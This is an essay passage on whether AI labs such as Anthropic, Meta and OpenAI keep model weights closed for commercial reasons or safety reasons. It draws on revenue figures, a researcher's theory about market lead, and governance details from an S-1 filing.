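One possible answer is that it doesn't matter that Muse Spark trailed the best closed models, because sales depend on whether customers can get an equally good model for free. Open models were about four months behind the leaders on average, so a closed model that was two months behind could still have been better than anything people could download. Habibi also measured each model's lead over the best open model, not its distance from the best closed one. This answer would explain the decision only if Muse Spark did lead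 the open models, and it was stronger in some areas than others.

Meta may also have been protecting a business it hoped to build. Its plans for subscriptions, an API and a personal agent gave it a commercial reason to keep the model exclusive even before they brought in revenue. But a business explanation that counts hoped-for revenue can fit many different decisions. Safety remains a serious alternative explanation, given the results of Meta's own biology tests.

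### Why was Anthropic closed before it had much to sell?

Anthropic's revenue was running at $87 million a year in January 2024, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By then it had kept the weights of several Claude models private. Publishing them would have cost it very little in current sales.

Anthropic's investors were paying for future sales, which came quickly. Annualized sales reached $1 billion by December 2024 and $9 billion by the end of 2025. A young company also has less to gain from releasing a free model, because it has few other products that the model could help. Habibi's theory predicts that such a company will stay closed, and that the most open companies will be those with a substantial but not overwhelming share of the market for products that use AI.

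Like Anthropic, Mistral was a start-up with little revenue in 2023, but it released Mixtral's weights that December. So a young company's finances did not force it to keep its weights closed. Anthropic's founders had a choice, and Amodei had worried about releasing weights since GPT-2.

Anthropic's policy has also stayed the same while its income rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Because the policy predates this income, it is unlikely to be only a way of protecting it. But abandoning the policy would now cost Anthropic much more, and its motives for keeping it may have changed.

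Anthropic's legal structure allows it to put other aims before profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's founders will also control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. They could therefore keep Claude closed for safety reasons even if publishing its weights were more profitable, though this doesn't show that they have ever faced that choice.

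### When two motives favour the same decision

Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate mainly because both depend on how capable a model is. A model that finds faults in software better than any other is worth more to customers and more useful to hackers. Habibi found that companies are less likely to publish models with a large lead, which is roughly what one would expect whether a company cared only about revenue or only about misuse.

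If either revenue or concern about danger would have been enough for OpenAI to keep GPT-4 closed, the decision isn't evidence of which motive was stronger. Asking the executives helps only a little, because they have reason to mention safety to legislators and revenue to investors, and they may sincerely believe both.

The commercial and political reasons for releasing gpt-oss are hard to separate, because a free American model served both and Altman did not need to decide which mattered more to him.

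Safety and commercial motives can be distinguished only in unusual cases. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 when it had no language model to sell, which suggests a safety motive. Its decision to keep o3 closed suggests a commercial one, as do Google's and Anthropic's decisions to keep withholding old models.

A decision that cost a company money would be much better evidence of its motives. The company might publish the weights of a profitable model because tests had shown it to be safe, or withhold the weights of a model it had no prospect of selling. Anthropic may eventually face the first choice if GRAM, or another method of deleting dangerous knowledge, works on a model as large as Claude.
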